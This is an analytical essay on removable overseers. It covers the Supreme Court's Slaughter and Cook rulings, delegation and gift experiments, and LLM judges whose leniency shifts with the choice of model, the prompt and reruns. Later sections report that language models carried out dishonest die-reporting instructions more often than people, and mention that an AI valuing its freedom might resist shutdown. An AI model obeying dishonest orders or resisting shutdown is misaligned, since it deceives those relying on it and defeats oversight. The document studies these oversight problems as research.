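The two sides largely agree about how a removable official behaves. Roberts wants removal at will because it makes officers subordinate to the president. Sotomayor quotes the 1935 Court's statement that nobody can count on an official to resist someone who can dismiss him at will. They disagree about whether the president or the law should come first when the two conflict.

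Sotomayor also recalls Justice Joseph Story, who feared in the nineteenth century that an unlimited power of removal would deter people of high character from public service. If he was right, the threat of removal also affects who applies. A lawyer who values her own judgement may turn down a post she could lose for using it. That risk matters much less to a lawyer who expects to agree with the president.

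The dissent is less consistent about how much removal matters. Sotomayor argues that the president already had enough control because he names the commission's chair, his budget office can affect its policies, and he could always dismiss a member for neglect or misconduct. The commission's priorities did shift from one administration to the next while its members were protected from removal. But if those means of control are so effective, losing the protection should change the commission's work less than she fears. Both of her claims can be true if a new chair sets the general direction and protection matters mainly in the few cases where a president wants a particular firm punished or spared.

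Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress has given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents would not control them. Now the president does, and Congress would probably need enough votes to override his veto to take that power back. Gorsuch added that the administration has also reclassified tens of thousands of civil service positions so that their holders lose much of their protection against dismissal. This change affects the problem Jo described, in which a new head inherits staff with views of their own. A president who can dismiss both the head and the staff has less need to choose a head who will offset the staff's views.

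The Congressional Research Service says Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. It could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a larger majority than usual, before an agency can act. On a commission balanced between the parties, the second rule would give the minority a veto. But the agency might then be unable to act, which would suit a president who wanted it to do nothing.

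### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court rejected Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board. Joe Biden appointed Cook, whose term runs for 14 years unless the president removes her for cause. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing her over claims that she had described two homes as her primary residence in mortgage documents before she took office. She denies fraud, and nobody has charged her with a crime. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*, no president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 112 years.

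The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the government argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts can review the president's reasons and that Cook should have received notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump maintained that his social media announcement was notice enough.

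The ruling doesn't define cause precisely. It calls for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's work. The threshold matters a great deal for p, because if any past mistake on a form counted as cause, a president could search the records of a governor who annoyed him and ignore the same mistake by one who didn't. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep could become "a ready pretext" for removal (quoted in The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s unprecedented bid to fire Fed’s Cook*, 2026).

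Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. To explain why the Fed may keep a protection that the trade commission must lose, the Court pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the currency in the country's early decades without full presidential control. The economists' argument that governments are tempted to create surprise inflation gives a better reason for treating a central bank differently, but the Court did not need it.

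The four dissenters gave different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that the law required only "a cause" and that the mortgage allegations were one. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court had settled difficult questions before any lower court had established the facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional position was not at issue in the case and saw a serious tension with *Slaughter*. The government had not disputed that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from removal.

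Cook is therefore only partly protected. Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing prevents the president from "trying again" with proper notice, and Trump soon did. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026) reported in August that the White House had written to Cook with largely the same allegations and given her until the 26th to respond. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), a law firm's November note, reports that the committee plans a closed hearing on 14 December and will then recommend whether there is cause to remove her.

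The committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the acting head of the government's ethics office. The president can dismiss the adviser at will, and after *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the other two at will as well. Cook's lawyer has questioned whether they can be impartial. The retention condition applies to them too, because the person who can dismiss them has already announced his view of the case they have to judge.

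### Has the watchdogs' work changed?

The two rulings settle much about whom a president may dismiss, but they are not evidence that any watchdog has become more obedient. The justices argued mainly from history, precedent and the structure of the Constitution, and their claims about how officials respond to threats are mostly predictions.

Statements by the people involved don't settle the matter either. The Associated Press quotes Cook as saying that Trump tried to oust her because she refused to give in to political pressure over interest rates. If so, the threat failed in her case. But an official who had given in would probably not announce it, so we learn more from public statements about those who resist.

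Trade commissioners lost their legal protection from removal in June 2026, but its practical value had been falling for more than a year. In May 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of two other agencies while their lawsuits continued, and it later did the same with Slaughter. A commissioner following these cases would have adjusted long before the final judgment. A study comparing the months before and after June 2026 might therefore find no effect, even if the threat of removal had greatly changed commissioners' behavior.

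The dismissals also changed who was in office. If the trade commission now brings fewer cases against the president's allies, the reason may be that the two Democrats have gone, that the remaining members fear him, that they agree with him, or that the White House reviews the agency's rules. A fall in the number of audits by inspectors general could reflect empty posts. To isolate the effect of the threat, researchers would have to follow officials who served throughout and look at decisions on which they and the president disagreed. There are few such officials, and a quietly dropped investigation may leave no public trace.

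The studies of judges had thousands of similar cases and election dates known in advance. Researchers could compare sentences for similar crimes early and late in a term, and check the results against retiring judges. A commissioner who can be removed on any day faces no fixed date. If the threat affects her work, it may do so steadily from her first week, leaving researchers no unaffected period for comparison.

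## Laboratory experiments with chosen and instructed agents

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who picks whom and whether the two will meet again. However, most participants are students playing for a few euros, and few of them oversee anybody. Some divide money between strangers, which is very different from inspecting a factory. Others do work closer to an auditor's, because they buy a product for an absent client or report the roll of a die when somebody would prefer a different result.

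### Hiring someone else to be selfish

In the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, one person gets a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. Many people give something. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, added agents to the game. In three experiments, principals repeatedly either decided for themselves how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

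The principals could get ungenerous decisions without ordering them. An agent who hoped to be hired again had a reason to favor the principal, and a principal who disliked an agent's generosity could choose a different agent in the next round.

In an invented example, three agents each have 10 tokens to divide and, left to themselves, would give the recipient 4, 2 and 0. If principals hire at random, the recipient gets 2 tokens on average. If principals try each agent once and then stay with the one who gives least, the recipient gets nothing from the fourth round on. This is a selection effect, since no agent has changed her behavior. But the agent who used to give 4 now has no work, and she may give less to win some back. That works like a retention incentive, and it makes her less generous with every principal, including those who would have let her give. Both effects can occur when principals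 hire repeatedly, so one can't tell from the low payments how much came from replacing agents and how much from agents adapting.

Hamman and colleagues suggest that principals may delegate to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behaviour. Someone who would feel bad about keeping all 10 tokens may feel better if an agent keeps them for her. Similarly, a factory owner who would never ask an auditor to hide a violation might change auditors until he finds one who doesn't report it.

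Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, report an apparently opposite result. They let principals choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave recipients less than agents did. Perhaps these principals didn't mind being selfish in person and so had no use for an agent. If so, the result partly reflects a difference between principals who delegate and those who don't. An agent's harshness probably also depends on how much she gains by pleasing the person who hires her.

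### People who know that someone chose them

An agent may also favour the person who chose her even when she has nothing more to gain by it. This is called the obligation effect. In *I want YOU!*, Brandts, Güth and Stiehler (2002) looked for it in groups of three. One participant, the selector, could either take a small sum and leave the other two with nothing, or give it up and let one of them, the allocator, divide 12 German marks (about €6) among all three as he liked.

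In half of the sessions, the selector chose the allocator after reading both candidates' answers to a personality questionnaire, and in the other half a random draw decided. Everyone played three rounds and never met the same person twice, so no allocator could earn a second appointment by being generous. A purely selfish allocator would have kept all 12 marks whether he had been chosen or drawn at random.

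In the first round, the allocators whom a selector would have to choose kept 6.75 marks on average, compared with 8.65 for those whom a draw would appoint. Thirteen of the 20 allocators in the first group kept half the money or less, compared with 7 of the 20 in the second. But the difference in average marks kept shrank to 1.40 in the second round and 0.40 in the third, and wasn't statistically significant in either. A later version of *I want YOU!* also reports that the effects weaken over time. The participants didn't learn any earlier results until the end, so disappointment can't explain the decline. Brandts and colleagues suggest that participants responded more emotionally at first and with more thought later.

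For overseers, favouritism towards the appointer matters more than general generosity, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the first round, chosen allocators gave the selector an average of 3.30 marks and the third person 1.95, a significant difference. Randomly drawn allocators gave 1.95 and 1.40, which do not differ significantly. However, the two groups divided in almost the same way. Among chosen allocators, 6 favoured the selector, 2 favoured the third person and 12 treated them alike, and among randomly drawn allocators the numbers were 5, 2 and 13. One chosen allocator gave the selector all 12 marks. Without him, the gap between selector and third person falls from 1.35 marks to about 0.80, not far from the 0.55 among the randomly drawn.

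The design may also have weakened any gratitude, because allocators had to write down what they would do in the job before they knew whether they had it. Still, it made no difference whether the selector had to give up 3 marks or 6 to let them decide, which is odd if they felt indebted to her.

It is unclear how well the selectors could tell which allocators would be generous to them. In the first round, the seven allocators they picked gave them 2 marks on average, less than the 3 they had given up, while the thirteen they did not pick would have given them 4. In the second round, the allocators they picked were more generous, with an average of 3.14 marks compared with 1.46 from the others. In the third, only two selectors let anyone divide the money, and they got 7 marks on average, compared with 1.39 from the allocators nobody picked. Brandts and colleagues see a hint that selectors learned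 to pick allocators who favoured them, but there are too few observations to support a firmer conclusion.

Montinari, Nicolò and Oexl (2015), in *The gift of being chosen*, had employers choose between a more able and a less able worker for a fixed wage. The chosen workers put in more effort than the employer could enforce. When employers could also send the chosen worker a message, the less able workers worked significantly harder than the able ones, more than making up for the difference in ability. Presumably they were more grateful because they had less reason to expect the job. The same effect would be worrying in oversight, because a firm that picks a mediocre auditor could get someone who is both worse at finding violations and more eager to please.

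### A gift from an interested party

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) ran a stronger test of obligation, using gifts. In *You Owe Me*, they asked students in Munich to choose between two producers' products for a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs for the client, such as 5 or 11 points. The chosen producer earned 16 points and the other earned nothing.

The decision maker got a fixed wage of 20 points and an explicit instruction to choose what was best for the client. In each round, one of the producers could first pay 1 point to send her a gift of 2 points. He had to decide before he knew what either product was worth, so the gift was not a signal of quality. Players changed partners after every round, and neither the client nor the producers ever found out which product she had chosen, so she had no reason to expect anything in return for a favour.

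Decision makers chose the product their clients wanted in 92% of cases when gifts were impossible, so they understood the instruction and were willing to follow it. That share fell to 64% when gifts were possible. The table shows how often they chose the product of the producer who could send a gift.

| Average payoff of his product to the client, compared with the other | Gifts impossible | Gift sent | Gift withheld |
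|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points higher | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Equal | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 points lower | under 10% | 47% | almost never |
| 6 points lower | under 10% | 49% | almost never |
| All cases | 34% | 68% | 21% |

When the gap was 6 points, no sensible client could have preferred the giver's product, whatever his attitude to risk. Decision makers still chose it almost half of the time after receiving a gift worth a tenth of their wage.

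They also punished producers who could have sent a gift and didn't, which affects how obligation should be measured. The gap between producers who sent a gift and those who withheld it is 47 percentage points, of which 34 are favouritism relative to a world without gifts and 13 are resentment. A study that compared an auditor's reports on firms that hired her with her reports on firms that had turned her down could mix favouritism with resentment in the same way. Using firms assigned to her by lottery as the comparison would avoid this.

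#### Generosity at someone else's expense

Malmendier and Schmidt explain the result with a small change to a standard model. The decision maker cares about the client and both producers, at first equally. Whichever product she picks, one producer earns 16 points, so only the client's interest can tip the balance. A gift multiplies the weight she puts on the giver by some number k, which is greater than 1 and differs between people. If the giver's product is worse for the client by Δ points, she still chooses it when

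16k > 16 + Δ, or k > 1 + Δ/16

Choosing the giver's product requires a k above 1.125 when the gap is 2 points and above 1.375 when it is 6. In the table, about the same share of people chose the giver's product at both gaps, so few people can have had a k between these two values. The gift influenced most people either very little or a lot, and some may have followed a rule of buying from whoever gave them something.

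In another version of the experiment, the decision maker bought the product for herself instead of for a client. If she counts her own points fully and other people's at a fraction α, she chooses the giver's worse product only when k is above 1 + Δ/(16α). With α at a quarter and a gap of 6 points, k must exceed 2.5. Fewer than 5% chose the giver's product when it was 6 points worse, so people returned the favour much less readily than when a client bore the loss.

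An overseer is nearly always in that position, since other people bear the loss if she lets a violation pass.

#### Did they know?

The producers admitted afterwards that they had sent gifts to influence the decision, and nearly all decision makers had recognized this. Standard theories of reciprocity assume that people repay kind intentions, so they don't easily explain why people would knowingly repay an attempt to manipulate them.

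The decision makers, who earned more for accurate estimates, also judged their own choices accurately on average. They estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted in 64.0% of cases, and the true figure was 63.9%. They thought other decision makers had done so less often, in 57.9% of cases. An overseer's confidence that she is less biased than her colleagues is therefore weak evidence that she is, but her estimate of her own bias may be quite accurate if she has a reason to give it honestly.

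Of the 24 decision makers, 15 strongly agreed that the gifts had influenced them. Ten of those 15 said they liked a producer better for sending a gift, eight thought he deserved the sale, and only three strongly felt obliged to buy from him. Much of the gifts' influence therefore seems to have come from ordinary liking rather than obligation, and liking is harder to guard against because it doesn't feel like a debt.

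### Disclosure, larger gifts and a share of the profit

Malmendier and Schmidt also tried some common remedies. In the first, disclosure, they told the client which product the decision maker had chosen and who had sent a gift. Decision makers knew in advance that the client would be told. They chose the giver's product in 65% of cases, compared with 68% without disclosure, which is no real change. The client could not dismiss or punish anyone, so this tested only shame. Disclosure may work better when the person who receives it can act on it.

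The null result is also less certain than it looks. When the giver's product was 6 points worse, its share was about half without disclosure and a quarter with it. That difference was not statistically significant, but only 12 decision makers took part in these sessions. Shame may have some effect when the favouritism is obvious.

When the researchers tripled the gift to 6 points, the giver's product won less often, in 50% of cases. *You owe me* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, which covers 740 students, also reports that the larger gift had less effect. Decision makers may have been less moved because they had come to expect the large gift, which producers sent 92% of the time, or because the attempt to buy them was too obvious.

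This makes it risky to extrapolate from a gift of 2 points to a job. An appointment to one of Brazil's audit courts, well paid and secure until retirement, is a very large gift, but these experiments don't support a simple rule that bigger favours produce more loyalty. An appointee who thinks she earned the post on merit may feel no obligation.

The last remedy let clients offer the decision maker a bonus worth a tenth of what the clients earned, and about a quarter of them did. When decision makers had this offer, the gift no longer had any effect if the giver's product was 6 points worse. When clients could have offered the bonus but didn't, decision makers chose that same product after a gift in 67% of cases, compared with 49% when there was no bonus scheme, though the difference could be due to chance. The accuracy pay in Gujarat worked on a similar principle, but it came from a central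 pool. This is an advantage because clients who have to offer the bonus themselves may cause offence if they don't.

### Instructions that nobody enforces

Everyone in the gift experiment had the same instruction, so we can't tell from the results what the instruction itself achieved. *Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Principals offered agents a flat wage and set targets they could not enforce. The agents then chose how hard to work and how much to give to, or take from, a third party.

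On average the agents took from the third party, and those with a more generous disposition did not give more. But the terms of the contract systematically affected both agents' effort and how they treated the third party, even though agents faced no penalty for breaking them. A mandate that nobody checks can evidently influence people, although it has no effect in the threshold model. An agent may learn from a written target what others consider fair, or she may prefer to do what she agreed to do.

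These principals mostly set targets within ethical limits. But an agent's conscience may work against an order to do something plainly wrong.

### Dishonest orders to people and machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied such orders in a series of experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). One used a familiar test of honesty, in which participants report the roll of a die and have a financial reason to report a high number. An honest person reports a six about one time in six, and a complete cheat reports it every time.

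Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release, describes three methods:

- With rules, participants told the machine exactly which number to report for each possible roll.
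- With examples, they trained it on the records of an earlier player, and could pick one who was honest, one who cheated occasionally or one who always reported a six.
- With goals, they set a seven-point scale that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

According to the PsyPost news report *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves, but only about 75% were honest when they wrote rules for the machine. Cheating was more common still when the instructions were less explicit. Someone who moves a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine, and so doesn't have to write an obvious lie such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".

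These shares describe the people giving the instructions. The machines in this part of the research followed their settings and could not refuse. The result resembles what Hamman and colleagues found, because in both cases more people got something done through an agent than would have done it themselves. It also means that a vague goal can be convenient for whoever writes an overseer's mandate, because a company can tell its internal inspectors to "support the business" without asking anyone to overlook a violation.

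#### Who refuses?

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to other people or to large language models, which can in principle refuse. Köbis and colleagues found that participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

The researchers then gave the models safeguards, which were instructions not to cheat. The models now had two contradictory instructions, one from the person who wanted to cheat and one from whoever had written the safeguard. Prohibitions that named the specific misconduct made the models comply with dishonest instructions less often, but usually did not stop them from complying altogether.

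Whoever writes a specific prohibition must know in advance what the cheating will look like. This is easy with a die, but it may be impossible to list every way in which an overseer's report on complicated work could mislead. A person who wants a dishonest report also has no reason to include the prohibition, so the model's developer or the service's operator would have to add it.

These findings concern models available by 2025. Developers can train a model to refuse particular requests, and newer models may refuse more often. The gap between people and models may therefore change, even though people's behavior probably changes slowly.

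### Choosing an agent or giving an order

The experiments suggest that choosing the agent matters more with people than with models that obey. Many people refuse a plainly dishonest order, but a principal who wants a selfish or dishonest result may get it by hiring someone who will deliver it unasked. If a model carries out the order anyway, selecting one adds little. This is an inference across separate studies, since no single experiment gave the same principals both people and models and let them either choose or give orders. The tasks also differ, because an agent who keeps money for her principal acts selfishly on the principal's behalf but does not lie to anyone.

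A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose 30% of people and 90% of models are willing to file a false report, and a safeguard lowers the share of willing models to 50%. An appointer can either give the order to one candidate at random or examine five candidates and pick a willing one, if there is one.

| Chance of getting the false report | One candidate at random | Best of five |
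|---|---|---|
| People (30% willing) | 30% | 83% |
| Models (90% willing) | 90% | over 99% |
| Models with a safeguard (50% willing) | 50% | 97% |

Letting the appointer choose the agent adds 53 percentage points with people, 47 with the safeguarded models and 10 with the obedient models. A safeguard that works only some of the time therefore gives a dishonest appointer a reason to look for a model that will comply. Someone who wants to prevent false reports would then have to control the choice of model as well as its instructions. Researchers can vary both with LLM judges, which are language models that grade other systems' output.

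The table makes two assumptions that favour the appointer. The first is that she can always recognise a willing candidate, whereas the selectors who read the questionnaires picked the less generous allocators in their first round. The second is that the five candidates are independent, which is reasonable for five strangers. But five copies of one model amount to a single candidate, and models from different companies may have learned to refuse the same requests. With two independent candidates, the chance of a false report from the safeguarded models would be 75%.

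Orders and appointments also leave different evidence. Ordering a person to lie is dangerous because she may refuse and tell someone. A model may not report anyone, but the written instruction can remain on file for an investigator to read. Someone who appoints a lenient overseer can leave no instruction, and can always say that she liked the candidate's experience.

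## AI models as judges: choosing the model or writing the prompt

An LLM judge is a language model that grades other systems' output. It might be given a question and an answer and asked to mark the answer right or wrong. Some judges score one answer at a time like this, while others compare two answers and pick the better one.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for AI judges. They can evaluate AI systems more cheaply than human graders, or pick the best of several draft answers before a user sees any of them. Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as the reward when training another model, which then learns to produce more of what the judge approves. If the judge misses a fault, the other model learns to repeat it.

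### What appointment, instruction and removal become

Appointing an LLM judge means picking a model or training one for the job. Instructing it means writing the prompt, which contains the instructions for handling each case. Removing it means switching to another model, often by editing one line of code. An AI company that tests its own product with an LLM judge may hold all three powers over its own overseer.

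An appointer can learn much more about an LLM judge than about a human candidate. She can run ten models on the same thousand cases and read every verdict before she picks one. The selectors in the laboratory had only a questionnaire, and at first they guessed badly. But many people who use LLM judges don't check them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

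A prompt also works differently from a human overseer's mandate, which in the threshold model binds only in the cases that somebody can check. An LLM judge receives its prompt with every case, and the prompt can affect the verdict even if nobody checks that verdict, though not necessarily in the direction the prompt's author wanted.

The judge also reads what the overseen party writes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) discusses this for models that decide legal disputes. A judge has to be open to good arguments to give the parties a fair hearing, but if she always sides with the better advocate, she is not deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis test models on 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges disagreed, so there is no agreed right answer against which to check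 a model's decision.

A developer can replace an overseer without the appointer's knowledge by updating the model behind an unchanged name. The appointer can avoid this by specifying a dated version, for as long as the developer offers it.

### A judge with no career

In the retention condition, B is the value of keeping the post, and for an LLM judge it seems to be zero. Kolt (2026) makes a similar argument in *Governing AI Agents* about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rewards and penalties work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation, which AI systems don't care about by default. Developers could build systems that do, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An AI auditor that valued its own income would have a conflict of interest, and one that valued its own freedom might resist a shutdown.

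An engineer can still write in the prompt that the judge will be replaced if it approves bad answers. This may change the verdicts, but the threat is only another instruction and would work equally well if it were false.

Even so, a company that replaces judges when they fail its products can end up with lenient ones, as it would with a retention incentive, without any judge responding to an incentive. Suppose all of a company's products ought to fail review. Half of the available judges pass such products 20% of the time, and the other half 80%. The company picks a judge at random, keeps it until it fails a product, then draws another at random. A strict judge lasts 1.25 reviews on average and a lenient one lasts 5, so lenient judges handle 80% of reviews in the long run. The products pass 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the company drew a new judge for every review.

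This is a selection effect, since no judge has changed. It can happen without bad faith, because the engineers may sincerely believe that a judge that failed their product must be faulty. To an outsider, it would look as if the company's overseers had learned to fear dismissal. The remedy for human overseers works here too. If the company has to commit to a model for a fixed number of reviews, it can't replace the model early for giving a strict verdict.

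The judge's developer does have business to lose. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Jacob and Shapira that the makers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputation and could train their systems accordingly. A developer that sells judges to AI companies is in much the same position as the audit firms that Gujarat's plants hired. If customers drop strict judges, the developer may make the next version more lenient. This is conjecture, but it suggests that when the overseer is a machine, the retention incentive may lie with its developer.

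#### How much of the theory still applies

The theory of delegation therefore applies only partly to LLM judges. The threshold t in the model of missed violations describes a tendency, whatever its cause, so it can describe a language model as well as a person. So can α in Aghion and Tirole's model, which measures how well the agent's wishes fit the principal's. This is why results about selection mostly still apply, but applying results that depend on an agent's effort, fear or ambition requires evidence that the system has something similar.

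Kolt adds that conventional incentives often address the wrong problem. They target bad motives, like those of a disloyal manager, but an AI system often fails because it cannot do an unfamiliar task. A reward for honesty would not help a judge that can't follow a mathematical proof. Competence is addressed by choosing the judge, and the theory covers it among the exceptions to the ally principle.

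A more basic limit is that economists' models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. If a principal pays for high test scores without considering that the agent might leak the questions, a model can show that she will regret the contract. But the modeller has to add the overlooked action, so the model can't predict how likely real principals are to overlook one. Conclusions drawn from these models about capable AI systems depend heavily on such assumptions.

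Kolt considers using AI systems to monitor other AI systems promising but potentially dangerous. Humans can't keep up with systems that work at great speed and scale. But the monitors can fail in the same ways as the systems they watch, and people may trust the arrangement too much. However, AI systems can keep detailed records, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

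### Ten models and three prompts

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had different models judge the same cases under different prompts. They took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right.

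They used ten models from seven developers. Each model worked with three prompts, which differed in detail:

- The minimal prompt gave only a short instruction.
- The middle prompt had fuller instructions and four examples.
- The detailed prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

They also set each model to a low or a medium level of reasoning effort, which made 60 judges in all.

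The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst of the 60 was right 92.7% of the time. But they made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define a judge's leniency as the share of its errors in which it passes a bad answer. If a judge makes ten errors and passes a bad answer in eight of them, its leniency is 80%.

#### What the detailed prompt changed

Leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the detailed one, and it fell in nine of the ten models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff correctly conclude that detailed prompts make judges stricter. But leniency is a share of errors, so it can fall because a judge passes fewer bad answers or because it fails more good ones. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, with 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

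| Prompt | Errors | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Middle | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Under the detailed prompt, a quarter fewer bad answers passed, but three times as many good answers failed. The increase in good answers failed would alone have lowered leniency to 59%, while the decrease in bad answers passed would alone have lowered it only to 77%. Most of the fall in leniency therefore came from wrongly failing more good answers.

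GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, passed 22 bad answers with either prompt, but its total errors rose from 31 to 78 with the new one. Its leniency, the share of its errors that came from passing bad answers, therefore fell from 71% to 28%. A company that tracked only leniency would wrongly conclude that the new prompt had made the model pass fewer bad answers.

#### Model against prompt

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the effects of the model and the prompt by changing one at a time and averaging the size of the resulting difference. They also sorted the questions by how much the 60 judges agreed. All the judges gave the same verdict on 429 questions, at least 90% agreed on another 124 "near-agreement" questions, and the remaining 47 were ambiguous.

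| Average effect of a change | Change of prompt | Change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, all items | 18.1 points | 23.2 points |
| Leniency, near-agreement items | 43.3 points | 38.4 points |
| Leniency, ambiguous items | 5.6 points | 15.7 points |
| Verdicts that flipped, ambiguous items | 17.5% | 36.5% |

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt overall, and much more on the ambiguous items, which leave the most to an overseer's own judgement. The prompt had the larger effect on leniency only on the near-agreement items, and that result is based on few errors because, by definition, hardly any judge got these items wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, has a leniency of 0% there because its only errors were failing five good answers. With the detailed prompt, two models made more than half of all the errors on these items.

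An overseer's principal will usually care most about the bad answers the overseer approves. The table below compares the most lenient and strictest models on this measure, with 1,200 verdicts per cell.

| Bad answers passed | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 |

Replacing the lenient model prevents 58 bad passes with one prompt and 57 with the other. Using the detailed prompt prevents 13 with one model and 12 with the other. The two effects add here, whereas they multiply in the threshold model. This may be because an LLM judge receives its prompt with every case, so the prompt's effect doesn't depend on which cases somebody can check, but two models are too few to tell.

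These two models are extremes. With the minimal prompt, any two models differed by about 17 bad passes on average, while the detailed prompt changed a single model's count by about 9. Without Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures are about 10 and 8, so much of the advantage of choosing the model comes from that one unusually lenient judge. Someone looking for a lenient judge will find it in an afternoon, though a random pick would probably miss it.

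#### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment compared ten models and three prompts that varied in detail. None of the prompts told the judge to be lenient, so the experiment measures how much verdicts shift when nobody is trying to skew them. A prompt that told the judge to pass anything doubtful might have a much larger effect, especially since language models have proved more likely than people to follow dishonest orders.

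The judges also had an answer key, which few overseers have. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the large majority's verdict as correct on 553 of the 600 items, so a mistake that nearly all the models share would count as correct.

In a second task, judges rated about 500 sentences for positivity or toxicity, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of human volunteers. The choice of model was less clearly the largest influence here. Changing either the prompt or the model shifted the average toxicity rating by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and changing the numerical scale shifted it by 0.19. The ranking of models also depended on the design, so the best judge under one prompt may be one of the worst under another. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, came first in four of the twelve toxicity designs and ninth in two others.

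Averaging the ratings of three AI judges built on different models brought the result 35 to 37% closer to the human average. Larger Italian towns have a board of three auditors, which may help for the same reason. But a panel offers little protection if an interested party picks all three members.

### Verdicts that change on their own

A verdict that flips after a change of prompt might have flipped anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results hint at how much this matters. Changing the reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, but it still flipped 13.5% of verdicts on ambiguous items, not far below the 17.5% for a change of prompt.

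In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested the effects of changing an AI judge's instructions and of changing the judge itself. She used 500 mathematics and coding tasks from Arena-Hard, a test that compares AI models, and kept two models' answers fixed. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, judged which answer was better under eight sets of instructions. Yorke ran each set at least twice, unchanged. In a smaller test in May, she kept the original instructions and replaced the judge.

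| What changed | Tasks with a different outcome | Beyond an unchanged rerun | Change in overall score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.2% | – | about 1 |
| Added a description of the task as coding help | 23.3% | 2.1 points | +0.5 |
| Told the judge to put accuracy first | 26.9% | 5.7 points | −0.5 |
| Asked for a verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 20.5 points | −4.1 |
| Replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.3% | 19.0 points | under 0.2 |
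| Replaced the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | about 16 points | −4.0 |

The outcome is a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie. The third column subtracts the disagreement between reruns of the original setup. Yorke's preferred estimates also account for the new setup's consistency and are somewhat higher, at 28.2 points for the verdict without reasoning and 6.7 for accuracy first.

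The choice of judge again seems to matter more than most changes of wording, though the most drastic prompt had about as much effect as switching models. That prompt also dropped the instructions to work out an answer first and to look for errors. It mainly made the judge call more ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of tasks, and it reversed the winner in only 4%. The results for the two replacement judges are less reliable, because Yorke ran each only once and the software around them also differed.

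The instruction to put accuracy first most resembles an ordinary mandate, and it changed only a few more outcomes than a rerun would have. Perhaps the judge ignored it, or perhaps the original instructions, which already mentioned errors, had the same effect. Yorke's data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody established which answers were actually better.

Anyone allowed to order a rerun has some of the power of someone who chooses the judge. This power matters most in close cases, since reruns changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and only about 5% of the clearest ones. If a doubtful product has a 40% chance of passing each run, a company that may run the same judge with the same prompt three times and keep the best result has a 78% chance of passing. Fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging the results would easily prevent this.

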